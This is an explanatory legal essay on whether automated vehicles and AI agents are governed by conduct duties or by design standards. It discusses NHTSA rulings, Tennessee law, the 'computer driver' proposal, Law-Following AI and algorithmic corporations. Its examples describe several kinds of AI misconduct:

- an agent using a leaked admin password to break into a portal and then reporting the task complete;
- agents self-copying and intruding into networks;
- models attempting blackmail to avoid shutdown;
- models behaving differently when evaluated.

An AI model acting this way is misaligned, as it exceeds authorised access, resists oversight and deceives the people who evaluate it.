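# AI agents under the law: actors bound by conduct rules, or products that must meet design standards

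## Rules for drivers, rules for vehicles, and the case where nobody drives

An automated vehicle is a car, van or truck that can drive itself for at least part of a journey. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running software, sending messages or paying for things, without a person approving each step. Both do work that people used to do. The law has rules about how people should behave when they drive or use computers, and rules about how makers should build machines that can do damage. Either set of rules could apply to a robotaxi that runs a red light or an agent that gets into a database without permission. Lawmakers have to choose which rules apply and who is responsible under them.

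The choice between conduct rules and design standards arose first on the road, because road law puts most of its duties on a human driver. Scholars have since begun to consider the same choice for AI agents, and *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) treats cars and agents side by side. The road rules are the natural place to start, whether or not they turn out to suit AI agents.

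### One crash, two bodies of law

A driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, and a police officer writes the driver a ticket. The driver has broken a conduct rule, a legal rule about how someone must behave in a situation, and would owe the fine even if the car had missed the cyclist.

The cyclist, who has a broken leg, sues. Drivers owe other road users a duty of care, which means they must be as careful as a reasonable person would be to avoid harming them. A driver who breaches that duty is liable in negligence for the harm that follows. *FELA—Negligence Defined* (2026), a Ninth Circuit model jury instruction for injury suits by railroad workers, contains the standard test, which compares a person's conduct with the care that "reasonably prudent persons would use under like circumstances".

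If instead the driver did brake, but the pedal sank to the floor because the brake hose had split, attention moves from the driver to the manufacturer. The hose had to meet a design standard, a legal requirement on how makers build and test a product, or on how it performs, before and while it is on sale. Federal standards in the United States cover brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts, airbags and steering columns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

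The cyclist can also sue the maker under product liability, the liability of makers and sellers for harm from a defective product. In the United States, as Weil and colleagues set out, this reaches defects in design, in manufacture and in the information that comes with the product. It is a form of strict liability, which means liability for harm without proof of carelessness. The cyclist has to prove that the hose was defective and that the defect caused the crash, and can leave alone the question of whether anybody at the factory was careless. (With a badly made hose that is simple enough. With a bad design, the line between a defective product and a careless decision gets thin, and driving software is nearly all design.)

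If the driver was delivering parcels for a courier firm, the cyclist can also sue the firm under vicarious liability, which makes one party, typically an employer, answer for a wrong that another commits while acting for it. The firm need not have done anything wrong itself, but the driver must have. Weil and colleagues think courts could plausibly extend the doctrine to AI agents that act for their designers or users, which raises the question of whether software can commit a wrong.

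Regulators also have ways to enforce the rules for vehicles. In the European Union and Britain, a maker needs type approval, an official certification before sale that a model meets set requirements. American makers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator steps in afterwards, mainly through recalls. A recall legally requires the maker to fix a safety defect in every unit, notify owners, and pay for the repair or provide a replacement. Makers of automated vehicles have sometimes completed a recall entirely through an over-the-air software update, according to the Congressional Research Service.

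Weil and colleagues write that most crash cases are negligence cases about the driver. Product liability comes in when evidence of a defect turns up, and even then the analysis typically begins with the care the driver took. When nobody is driving, lawyers don't have that starting point.

### Washington regulates the car, the states regulate the driver

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, sets vehicle standards, investigates defects and enforces recalls. The states license drivers, write and enforce traffic law, inspect vehicles and set insurance rules.

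Federal statute protects the division between rules for drivers and rules for vehicles. Under the U.S. Code's *Relationship to other laws*, once a federal standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may have its own standard on that aspect only if the two are identical. California therefore cannot require better brakes than the federal standard does, except on vehicles it buys for its own use. Under the same section, a manufacturer that has met every federal standard can still be liable at common law, the judge-made law under which the cyclist sued.

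The arrangement worked because the car and the driver were separate. An automated driving system is both, because its hardware and software do all the driving in the conditions it is designed for, with no human watching the road. It falls under federal authority as equipment, but it also makes decisions, such as whether to stop at a light, that the states have always supervised. By June 2026, 43 states had passed laws on automated vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those laws differ on permits and on whether a backup driver must sit in the vehicle. Congress has debated several bills but passed none that sets safety standards for these vehicles.

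Fischer (2026) explains in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, that the Department of Transportation's national strategy of September 2026 leaves the division between driver rules and vehicle rules unchanged. Fischer notes that the two overlap when an automated vehicle breaks a traffic law, because federal officials may treat the violation as evidence of a safety defect. That makes sense because, unlike a human driver's mistake, a software fault that makes a car run a red light may be shared by every car with the same software.

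### A treaty that required a driver

Many other countries faced a more direct obstacle in the United Nations' 1968 Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic*, which has 91 parties, not including the United States. According to a UK government memorandum (2021), the difficulty came from Article 8(1), which requires every vehicle to have a driver. *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, a law journal article, describes one reading under which only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate the vehicle counts as a driver. On that reading, at least some automated vehicles have no driver, and a country that allowed them on its roads would breach the convention.

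The parties accepted an amendment in January 2022, and it came into force on 14 July 2022, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*). Under the new Article 34 bis, the driver requirement is "deemed to be satisfied" while the vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical regulations, any applicable international instrument on vehicles and their parts, and domestic legislation governing operation (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS*, 2021). The effect is limited to the country where those domestic rules apply, so one country's permission does not bind its neighbour.

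The drafters treated the requirement for a driver as met when the system satisfies two conditions, one on how makers build it and the other on how it operates on the road. These conditions follow the older division between rules for vehicles and rules for drivers. The drafters did not name the system, a company or a passenger as the driver, and they left each country to decide who takes on the driver's duties. A country can therefore satisfy the treaty without having decided who should be ticketed for a traffic violation.

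### Which levels leave nobody driving

The usual vocabulary for all this comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, whose six levels NHTSA also uses.

| Level | Name | Who drives while the feature is on | What the person has to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No driving automation | The person | Drive, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The person | Drive, with help on either steering or speed |
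| 2 | Partial | The person | Supervise constantly while the car handles both steering and speed |
| 3 | Conditional | The system, in limited conditions | Be ready to take over on request |
| 4 | High | The system, in limited areas or conditions | Nothing |
| 5 | Full | The system, everywhere | Nothing |

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases each level on the feature in use and the roles that its design gives to the human and the system. A car can therefore be at Level 2 on one street and Level 4 on the next. How well the human performs the role does not affect the level, so someone who ignores the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver.

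The main legal divide falls between Levels 2 and 3 of driving automation. Sever and Contissa (2024), in *Automated driving regulations*, call this the most significant leap, because from Level 3 up the person can lawfully look away from the road and the manufacturer may become liable for a crash. At Level 3, though, the driver still bears some responsibility. Mercedes-Benz, whose Drive Pilot was the first fully certified Level 3 system in 2022, accepted legal responsibility for accidents caused by the system's mistakes but left drivers responsible for their own carelessness. Responsibility can shift during a trip, when the car signals the driver to take over.

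At Levels 4 and 5, a vehicle may have no human driver. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* describes the human's part as "system drives, you ride". Nobody sells a Level 5 vehicle, but Level 4 taxis already carry passengers in Atlanta, Austin, Las Vegas, Los Angeles, Phoenix and other cities.

If the car in the same crash is a Level 4 taxi, no human being drove it through the red light. The passenger had typed in an address and was looking at a phone. The company that owns the taxi had nobody in it. The company may employ remote assistants, Sever and Contissa's term for people who advise a vehicle from a distance without steering it, but the car sent them no request about this light. The engineers had finished that version of the software months earlier. The traffic code still requires drivers to stop, and engineers can write software that follows that rule, but in this crash there was no driver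 for the rule to bind. Negligence in its usual form has the same problem, because there was no person whose care a jury could compare with that of a reasonable person in the same circumstances.

Even when nobody drives, it is clear who must comply with design standards, because they bind the vehicle's maker. But many American standards assume a human at the controls, and rewriting them is slow and tedious. NHTSA has proposals under way to adapt the rules on gear selectors, windshield wipers and hand- or foot-operated brakes to vehicles that have no manual controls. Meanwhile, a maker of such vehicles has to ask for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Fischer reports that in 2026 NHTSA granted the first exemption for commercial robotaxis built without steering wheels or pedals.

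A vehicle can pass every design test on brakes, lamps and mirrors and still run a red light, because the people who wrote those tests left the driving to the driver. Regulators have started to fill this gap. In *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, a September 2026 announcement, the U.S. Department of Transportation promised the first federal safety standards for automated vehicle competency. A new UN regulation requires automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, as UN News (2026) reported. Once rules like these are in place, design standards will cover how a vehicle drives as well as how it is built.

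### The same gap away from the road

Weil and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that can autonomously plan and take actions to achieve goals that a user specifies. It differs from an ordinary AI tool in degree, acting more directly in the world, over longer tasks, and with less human instruction on how to do them.

Suppose a bookkeeper tells an AI agent to collect last year's invoices from a supplier. The supplier's portal rejects the login, so the agent finds an administrator's password exposed in a public code repository, logs in with it, downloads the invoices along with other customers' records, and reports the task complete. The example is realistic, since AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026.

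If an employee had done this, prosecutors could charge the employee under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute on computer intrusion, which punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. The supplier could also sue the employee and perhaps, through vicarious liability, the firm. But here no human intended the break-in, though the agent's steps look deliberate. The bookkeeper asked for invoices and knew nothing about any password. Neither the developer, the company that built and trained the AI, nor the deployer, the company that adapted it into a bookkeeping service, had heard of the supplier.

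This gap exists only where the software chose the method and no person knew. If the bookkeeper had told the agent to break in, the gap would not arise, and Weil and colleagues have no doubt that users are liable for harm when they misuse an AI system.

Under design rules, as with the taxi, someone can still be held responsible. Legislators could require developers to build agents that stop and ask a person when they meet a locked door, and the supplier could argue in court that an agent without that feature is defective. But courts would first have to decide whether the agent is a product or a service, a question Weil and colleagues raise about driving software. There is also much less to build on. NHTSA has issued vehicle standards since 1968, but the United States has no comparable set for AI agents.

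Another difference may explain why legislators addressed cars first. Road law required a driver, so a driverless car was arguably illegal until the law changed, and changing it meant at least considering who should take on the driver's duties. No comparable rule requires a human behind every login, so agents could go into general use without any legislature deciding who takes on the duties of the person they replaced.

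Lawmakers could answer that question in four ways, for cars and agents alike. They could put the duties on the system itself, so that the taxi must stop at the light and the agent must stay out of the portal, and then settle who pays when it fails. They could set the conduct rule aside and hold the maker to a design standard, which would treat the run light and the stolen password as defects. They could license a company to take over the driver's duties, as Britain did in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Spitler's *Rules of the Road* summarizes that law as shielding drivers and placing responsibility on companies. Or they could leave the duties with the person or firm that put the machine to work, which for the invoices means the bookkeeper and the bookkeeper's employer.

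## View one: the system itself is treated as an actor with duties

One way to close the gap that the driverless taxi opened is to keep the traffic code as it is and count the automated driving system as the driver. The red-light rule then binds the system, and no legislature has to write a new rule for how driverless taxis behave at junctions. People who take this view think a machine that does a person's job should meet the same standard as the person.

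A system cannot pay a fine or a hospital bill, though, so someone else has to answer for it. The lawmakers and scholars who have tried this approach disagree most about who that should be, and some have named nobody.

### What NHTSA told Google

In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how the federal vehicle standards applied to a car it was developing with no steering wheel or pedals. Google had left them out because it worried that passengers would override the software and make the car less safe. Many of the standards require a control or a warning light to be near the driver. The regulations define the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control, so nobody in Google's car could meet the definition.

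Google suggested several interpretations. NHTSA could treat the word "driver" as meaningless for this car and skip the provisions that used it, count the left front seat as the driver's position regardless of who sat there, or read "driver" as the self-driving system. In its February 2016 reply, NHTSA (2016) started from the last reading. It reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving."

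NHTSA's ruling was narrower than the popular reading of it, as in the title of IEEE Spectrum's *A Google Car Can Qualify As A Legal Driver*. The agency agreed to regard the system as the driver, but the brake standard requires a foot control. Because the system had neither feet nor hands, NHTSA concluded that the car would fail the standard as written. Warning lights had to be visible to the driver, which in Google's car meant the software, but the agency had no test for what software can detect and would not accept that the car complied. Google would need new rules or an exemption. NHTSA also limited the interpretation to the facts Google had described and warned that it might revoke the interpretation.

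All of this concerned design standards. NHTSA decided who counted as the driver for placing switches and lamps. It put no duty on the software to drive well, and Google still had to certify the car. IndustryWeek reported that Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx called the interpretation significant but added that makers still had to prove their vehicles met the federal standards.

### The driver in Tennessee

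Tennessee law treats a fully engaged automated driving system as the driver or operator when determining whether the vehicle's owner or lessee is liable for an injury, a death or property damage, and when determining who is liable for a traffic violation. Pocket Law's *Liability for Accidents Involving an Ads-Operated Vehicle* reproduces the statute.

Suppose the car that ran the light and hit the cyclist was privately owned, and the owner had switched the system on and followed the manual. In Tennessee the owner was not driving, so the cyclist can't easily sue the owner as a careless driver. The cyclist keeps any claims available under product liability and the common law, because the statute expressly preserves them. In practice that points to suing the maker over defective software, and a defect is more expensive to prove than a car running a light. If a police officer wants to write a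 ticket, the system is the violator, but the section doesn't specify who pays the fine for it.

The system counts as the driver only if someone operated it reasonably and in line with the maker's instructions and warnings, so an owner who ignored a warning about a dirty sensor could lose the protection. On this reading, the statute protects careful owners more than it imposes a duty on software. A taxi company that owns its cars could presumably claim the same protection, at least as their owner.

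Tennessee law therefore establishes who was driving, but it doesn't set a standard for the driving. A court could ask whether the system broke a traffic law, but it would have no guidance for judging a system that broke no particular law yet turned across the path of a speeding car that any sensible driver would have waited for. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in May 2026 that no legislature had yet adopted a "reasonable computer driver" standard.

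### The computer driver

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for more than 25 years, have drafted such a standard. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they propose that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". It is a legal fiction, meaning something that courts treat as true for a particular purpose whether or not it is. A court would treat software as if it could be careless, even if nobody believed that it could.

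The cyclist's case would then go much as it would against a human driver. The cyclist shows that the car ran a red light, without examining its software. The jury compares that behavior with the care it would expect from an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) proposes this wording to legislatures. If the computer driver, meaning the computer that controls the car's steering and other movements, took less care than that, it was negligent, and the manufacturer pays.

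In American law, someone who breaks a traffic rule without an excuse has automatically breached the duty of care, a doctrine called negligence per se. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, apply it to a case in which a man's car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian on a crosswalk while he sleeps in a reclining seat that the maker provided for napping. The police arrest him, but under Koopman and Widen's proposal the maker would be responsible, because it built the system that was driving.

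The standard is a reasonable driver, not an average one, as Koopman (2023) emphasizes in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*. National averages include drunk and distracted drivers. The maker keeps the defenses a human driver would have. If the cyclist was careless too, the maker can plead contributory negligence or comparative fault, which cancel or reduce an award when the victim shares the blame.

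The hard case is a car that passes control back to a person. At Level 3, a maker could say that the human should have taken over, and a driver who looked up half a second before the crash would be blamed for it. Koopman calls a person made to absorb the blame for a machine's failure a "moral crumple zone." The draft statute sets a period during the handover in which the human driver cannot be at fault as a matter of law. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman sort driving into four modes (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) and set rules for who has the main responsibility when one mode gives way to another. Without clear rules, they argue, the complexity of human-machine interaction would itself protect makers from liability.

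Makers can reply that their fleets may crash less than human drivers overall, so juries shouldn't punish them for the remaining crashes. Koopman and Widen answer that courts don't judge people that way. Somebody who saves a thousand lives doesn't get "a coupon for one free homicide". They imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90 percent, with every remaining death caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. The public would hardly accept that, and neither would a court hearing a case about one of those deaths. Treating the computer as the driver makes the maker pay for crashes in which the car drove carelessly, but it doesn't take a safer fleet off the road. A fleet that drives better should have fewer such crashes.

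### Why the fiction keeps the states in business

Widen and Koopman also want to preserve the division between federal and state authority. If the law treats the driver as equipment, supporters of federal control over driving can argue that existing federal authority over equipment covers it. Widen and Koopman think this could move the rules on who pays for crashes from the states to the federal government without anyone clearly deciding to do so. If the software is legally a driver, the old division still works, with federal regulators overseeing the hardware and its standards and state courts deciding whether the driver was careless.

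The present federal statute preserves common-law claims, so the greater danger is future legislation. The National Association of Consumer Advocates (2026) warned that the proposed SELF DRIVE Act would stop states from enforcing the rules of the road against automated vehicles. It argued that the bill would also threaten state negligence and product liability law, because the clause meant to preserve those claims is ambiguous. In February 2026, members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 12–11 to advance the bill, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Representative Debbie Dingell, a co-sponsor, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no.

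Koopman (2023) proposed a compromise to Congress in his House testimony, *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*. He asked for a single federal rule giving a computer driver the same duty of care that a human would have in the same conditions, with the maker responsible for any breach. The states would then apply their own tort law, and product liability would be a last resort.

Some scholars want to leave less to the states. Hubbard and Starger call the existing state laws an incoherent patchwork and want federal authorities to develop best practices and pay states to adopt them, as they did for commercial driver's licenses. Ng (2024), in *Back in the Driver's Seat*, wants a unified automated vehicle law. Their complaint is a fair objection to fifty separate statutes, but not to treating the computer as a driver. A duty of care would be uniform enough if Congress wrote it or states copied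 it from one model text, and Widen and Koopman published their statute as a model for legislatures.

### Software that has no duties to break

AI agents have no equivalent of the word "driver" that could be reinterpreted to cover them. The statutes that the invoice agent seemed to violate bind people and companies. Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, and the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan have compared telling AI systems to follow the law to telling cows or rocks to follow it. The instruction has no content because no law applies to cows or rocks. O'Keefe calls this the "Law-Grounding Problem" in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025).

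In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when their users want them to. As part of this proposal, they ask legislatures to make AI agents "legal actors", meaning entities that have duties under the law and to which the law attributes actions directly. A legal person, such as a human or a company, has rights as well as duties, but a legal actor need not have rights.

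Duties without rights are less strange than they sound, because the law already gives some people rights with few or no duties. Children have the full protection of the law but far fewer duties than adults, and a person in a coma has rights but practically no duties. Entities with duties and no rights are much rarer. The main historical case is slavery, which O'Keefe and colleagues raise and reject as a model. They concede that it still leaves a real question about whether a society could keep withholding rights from AI agents once those agents mattered to its economy and its courts.

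O'Keefe and colleagues argue that something is a candidate for duties if it can reason about a rule and change its behavior to fit, whether or not it is conscious. The usual objection is that an AI system is a tool, and that after a stabbing we blame the stabber and not the knife. O'Keefe and colleagues agree about ordinary knives, but they think that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit a murder with it, and could retract its own blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

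O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about replacing employees with workers that have no legal duties. A human assistant must obey only an employer's lawful instructions. If the bookkeeper had told an assistant to log in with a stolen administrator's password, the assistant could have refused, and would have been personally liable for going along with it. Refusals like this stop many of employers' worst ideas. An AI agent that carried out any instruction would remove that check, and O'Keefe and colleagues call such systems "AI henchmen". In one scenario, a president orders a team of military AI agents to kill a senator, and the agents hack the senator's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A soldier would have had a duty to disobey. Because the president might be immune from prosecution and the agents have no duties, there might be no legal check on the order at any point. This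 is why the proposal concentrates on government and other high-stakes uses, where suing somebody afterwards is a weak safeguard.

The duty would work mostly through the agent's design. Companies and governments are artificial actors too, and lawmakers don't rely on punishing them after they break the law. A state grants a corporate charter only for lawful purposes, a court can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law, and directors who knowingly make a company break it breach their own duties. O'Keefe and colleagues want the people who build, deploy or use AI agents to have a similar obligation to make sure the agents comply. This would make a conduct rule for the agent close to a design standard for its maker, but the standard would consist of a broad set of the laws that already bind people, instead of a separate list, drawn up by regulators, of things the agent must be able to do.

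Earlier scholars doubted this was possible because they assumed programmers would have to translate each law into code, but language models can read the law as written. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4, a model from 2023, applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time, although the models tested recalled the rules only 59.2 percent of the time. AI systems have improved greatly since then, and knowledge of the law now looks like the smaller problem. OpenAI and Anthropic had already written instructions against illegal conduct into the documents that guide their models.

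In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), the independent researcher Katalina Hernandez Delgado accepts most of the legal side but doubts the rest, and asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that optimizes for the wording will look for whatever the wording permits. An agent that follows the spirit has to work out what a rule is for and what would defeat its purpose, which takes the kind of moral and social judgment that the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary. The invoice agent, which found the password on a public page, is a good test. A literal-minded reader could decide that a published password is an invitation to use it. Most people know it isn't, but not from reading the statute.

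### Real duties or an "as if"

O'Keefe sets out two ways to solve the Law-Grounding Problem. On the actual approach, the legislature imposes duties on AI agents, so an agent can break the law in the same sense as a person can. On the fictive approach, saying that an agent "broke the law" is shorthand for saying that a human who did the same thing would have broken it.

The fictive approach has several advantages, as O'Keefe admits. It needs no new kind of legal entity. It probably matches what people mean when they say that a chatbot infringed a copyright. Lawyers already reason this way about immunity, since they can discuss whether a king acted unlawfully even though nobody can prosecute him. Legislators have started to use the approach too. Kolt (2026) points out in *Superintelligence and Law* that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act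 both describe some of the risks of advanced models as conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. The idea of a computer driver applies the same approach to cars.

O'Keefe still prefers actual duties, at least in some cases, for four reasons. He thinks the strongest is that the comparison with a human will stop making sense. An AI agent may soon copy itself, delegate to the copies, talk to hundreds of people at once, erase its own memory and use tools that no person can use. A jury would have to decide whether something that no human could do would be illegal if a human did it. He adds that legislators will want rules meant only for AI agents, such as a ban on an agent's erasing its own logs. The fictive test doesn't work for such a rule, because no human could break it.

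He also argues that vicarious liability requires agents to have real duties, because a firm is vicariously liable only for a wrong by its worker, and an agent without duties cannot commit one. Finally, he argues that giving an entity duties allows the law to give it rights later, if that turns out to be wise, without committing the law to do so.

The argument about vicarious liability is the weakest of these, as O'Keefe partly concedes, because a court could extend the fiction to cover the firm. Widen and Koopman's statutory approach does much the same by making the manufacturer responsible for the computer driver. Many people will see the point about rights as a reason against actual duties, because they don't want a legal category that makes it easier to grant rights to software. The argument about rules written only for AI agents is better, although a legislator could avoid the problem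 by imposing the same ban on the developer.

The legal fiction that a system is a person fits driverless cars more easily than it fits some agents. A driverless taxi at a junction does one thing in one place, as a human driver would, so a jury of drivers can judge it. The fiction still works for the invoice agent, since a clerk could have found the password and used it. It would be harder to apply to an agent that sent out a thousand copies to try a thousand portals, with each copy taking a step too small to be an offense. A court could perhaps ask how it would judge a thousand clerks acting together. How long courts can keep adapting the fiction this way is an empirical question, but it looks adequate for the ordinary wrongs that agents commit now.

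### Which agent did it

Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib go further than O'Keefe and colleagues. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), they argue that courts should be able to sanction AI agents themselves as well as the people behind them, for instance by taking the agents' assets.

Arbel and colleagues argue for treating AI agents as actors with duties because liability for principals, the people and firms that agents act for, reaches only some of the harm. Suppose a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage and the law could hold only Wal-Mart responsible. Sometimes the firm would deserve it, because a manager ordered the violence or ignored obvious signs. But often the firm could not have known, and watching every employee all the time would cost more than their work is worth. The employee knows the plan and can prevent the crime at no expense. Arbel and colleagues think AI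 agents are in the employee's position, because they make thousands of choices that no human reviews and pursue aims that don't quite match what anyone intended. They cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid a shutdown and stock-trading agents developed pump-and-dump schemes without being told to.

Arbel and colleagues say that legal penalties can work on software because an agent that changes its route when a tool is missing or a step takes too much computation will also change it when an action carries a legal penalty. The penalty only has to interfere with what the agent is trying to do, and the agent has to know about it. The agent needn't respect the law or fear anything. In their public simulation, models change their behavior as the expected legal penalties change. This is evidence that models take a stated penalty into account, but weaker evidence about what an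 agent will do in the middle of a long job when it estimates that nobody will notice. Arbel and colleagues themselves expect agents to try to hide their part in wrongdoing.

The court also has to find the right agent. In the paper's opening story, set in 2030, a homeowner lets an assistant speed up the Wi-Fi. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI comes to the homeowner's door because some of these programs used default passwords to connect through a defense contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody can trace the agent that authorized the route.

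Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human or a firm, much as banks must know their customers. "Thick" identity is harder to establish because it requires deciding where one agent ends and another begins. They illustrate it with twins, Anna and Betty. Betty misbehaves and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna achieves nothing. If the twins are happy as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will confess to everything and give Betty her savings, so the court has to punish both. A court that wants to deter AI agents therefore has to group them by the goals they share. The number of copies running or the company that trained them may be a poor guide.

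This difficulty mostly doesn't arise with cars. Every taxi in a fleet may run identical software, but each has its own body and license plate, and under the computer driver approach the same manufacturer pays whichever copy was driving. Copies become a problem when the penalty is supposed to fall on the software.

### Software with something to lose

A court cannot take anything from an agent that owns no property. O'Keefe and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they want agents designed to refuse illegal instructions without depending on threats. Arbel and colleagues address it by proposing a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold money, sign contracts and be sued in its own name, and each of its actions would carry a digital certificate showing outsiders which A-corp had acted and who owned it.

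The certificate handles thin identity. For thick identity, the proposal relies on self-interest. Agents need money and computing power whatever their goals, so the agents managing an A-corp would be careful to share control only with agents that had the same goals. Careless A-corps would waste their resources and disappear, and the survivors would behave like single actors with something to lose. If such a company committed a wrong, it would pay damages from funds it needed for its own purposes.

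This is an untested economic prediction, and it fits some agents better than others. The invoice agent existed to fetch some files, and once it had them, a fine could deter it only if it were part of something that lasted. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, saying they would be mostly useful for crime and might settle wherever the rules were loosest. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments can require proper registration at key points, such as access to American markets and computing power.

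Giving an AI agent legal duties may be easier than it sounds, because Hernandez Delgado finds working models in existing law. Spain recognizes entities without legal personality, such as investment funds and associations of apartment owners. These have their own tax numbers and assets, and a court can fine them in their own name. British authorised unit trusts work in a similar way, and a regulator must approve them before they operate. An AI agent could likewise have money set aside for it and a developer or administrator as its representative, and a regulator could cut off its computing power if it kept breaking the law. Hernandez Delgado also describes a draft idea by Gabriel Weil for rewarding agents as well as punishing them, in which trusted people would contract for a benefit on the agent's behalf and pass it on in whatever form the agent asked for.

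### Crimes that require intent

Intent matters little when a car runs a red light, because negligence concerns what the driver did and a traffic offense usually doesn't depend on the driver's state of mind. It matters more for the invoice agent, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access. If software can't intend anything, the agent could not have committed the offense even if the law gave it full duties. The law professor Ryan Calo wrote in 2015 that there was little to gain, and arguably much to lose, by pretending that the robots of the time had anything like intent.

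O'Keefe and colleagues answer that, for legal purposes, intention is mostly a matter of function. To intend something is roughly to have a plan that aims at it and to act to bring it about, and an agent can have such a plan whether or not it has any inner experience. Judges can't see into human minds either, so they infer intent from the circumstances, as they do for corporations. The evidence might be better than usual for an AI agent, because a court could look at the instructions it received, the information it had when it acted, and the written reasoning that many models produce as they work. For example, a log showing that the agent had a login rejected, searched for credentials, found an administrator's password and used it would be evidence that it intended to get around the restriction.

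That written reasoning doesn't always reflect what the model computed, so O'Keefe and colleagues warn against treating a clean log as proof of innocence. When intent can't be determined, they suggest dropping it from the offense. An agent would commit a version of the offense, marked with an asterisk, if it did the forbidden act in a situation where a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. This is sensible, but it turns a crime of intent into something much closer to negligence. The change may give the supplier a better basis for suing the bookkeeper's firm, but a prosecutor still has no person who meant to break in.

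### Whether the maker disappears behind the machine

Critics worry most that blaming the system lets its makers escape blame. The constitutional scholar Jack Balkin illustrates this with the golem, the clay figure that a rabbi brings to life in Jewish legend. When people criticize an algorithm, he writes, they are criticizing the rabbi, not the golem. On this view, talk of the machine's duties obscures the useful question of how to divide responsibility among humans.

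O'Keefe and colleagues reply that calling an agent an actor is more accurate, since its developers and users are creating and directing a new sort of actor, and that this ought to increase their responsibilities. They don't propose to change the ordinary liability rules. They think there is a greater risk in giving agents no duties, because a firm could then shed its own by replacing staff with software. Balkin agrees at least on this point, and he and Ian Ayres have argued that people shouldn't get a lighter duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one.

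The objection has some force against Tennessee's statute, which does not treat the owner as the driver and names no one to answer in the owner's place, so an injured person has only the remedies that general law offers. It has very little force against the computer driver, because the provision that makes the software a driver also makes the manufacturer responsible for it.

Law-Following AI falls somewhere between the two views, and its weak point is testing. Hernandez Delgado draws on research in which models behaved well when they could tell they were being evaluated and differently when they could not. She expects "performative compliance" from agents that have only learned to look lawful. She wants a benchmark that catches agents whose behavior changes with the context, and monitoring that continues after release. Without these, a developer whose agent broke into somebody's database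 could defend itself in court with the certificate from the agent's legal tests, so a duty meant to bind the agent would protect the developer.

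## View two: the system is a product and its maker answers for the design

People who hold the second view argue that if a duty on the agent ends up as a certificate in the developer's files, legislators might as well write the duty for the developer. They drop the idea that software can owe anyone a duty, and they treat the run red light and the stolen password as faults in a product that a company built and put on the market.

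### Why start with the maker

A human driver has about a second to decide what to do at each light that is turning red. Engineers settle most of a driverless taxi's behavior long before the trip, with time to try alternatives and reject the bad ones. Much of that behavior comes out of training and nobody chooses it line by line, but the maker still chooses the training, the tests and the release date. Legal pressure on the maker reaches the people who make those decisions while they can still change them.

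One software update can also change every car in a fleet, while a fine might make one driver careful for a month or two. Because the claim is against an identifiable company that sold the system, a court needn't treat the software as a person and ask what a reasonable computer would have done, whether software can intend a break-in, or which of a thousand copies to punish.

Fodouop (2023), in *The Road to Optimal Safety*, extends the argument, building on Steven Shavell's work on when lawsuits control a risk better than regulators do. In Fodouop's view, lawsuits were clearly the better choice for human drivers. Automated driving changes two of Shavell's factors: how much regulators know about the risk compared with private parties, and how much lawsuits and regulation each cost to run. An automated car's sensors capture about a terabyte of data in less than an hour. With that data, an agency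 could reconstruct a crash precisely in a simulator and tighten the standard for every maker. Fodouop calls this "crash-adaptive" regulation and wants it to take over work that American law now leaves to injury suits.

The agency is the weak part of the plan. When NHTSA ordered companies to report automated-driving crashes in 2021, it sent them a PDF form with a text box for describing the crash, and Fodouop found that the agency had not begun building the capacity to do better. AI agents would add another problem, because the record of what an agent did is often someone's private business correspondence.

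### American standards and the missing pedal

American makers certify their own vehicles against NHTSA's standards, which works only if they can tell whether a vehicle passes. Federal law requires the standards to be specific and objective, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Braking suits this system well because a test can show whether a car stops within a set distance.

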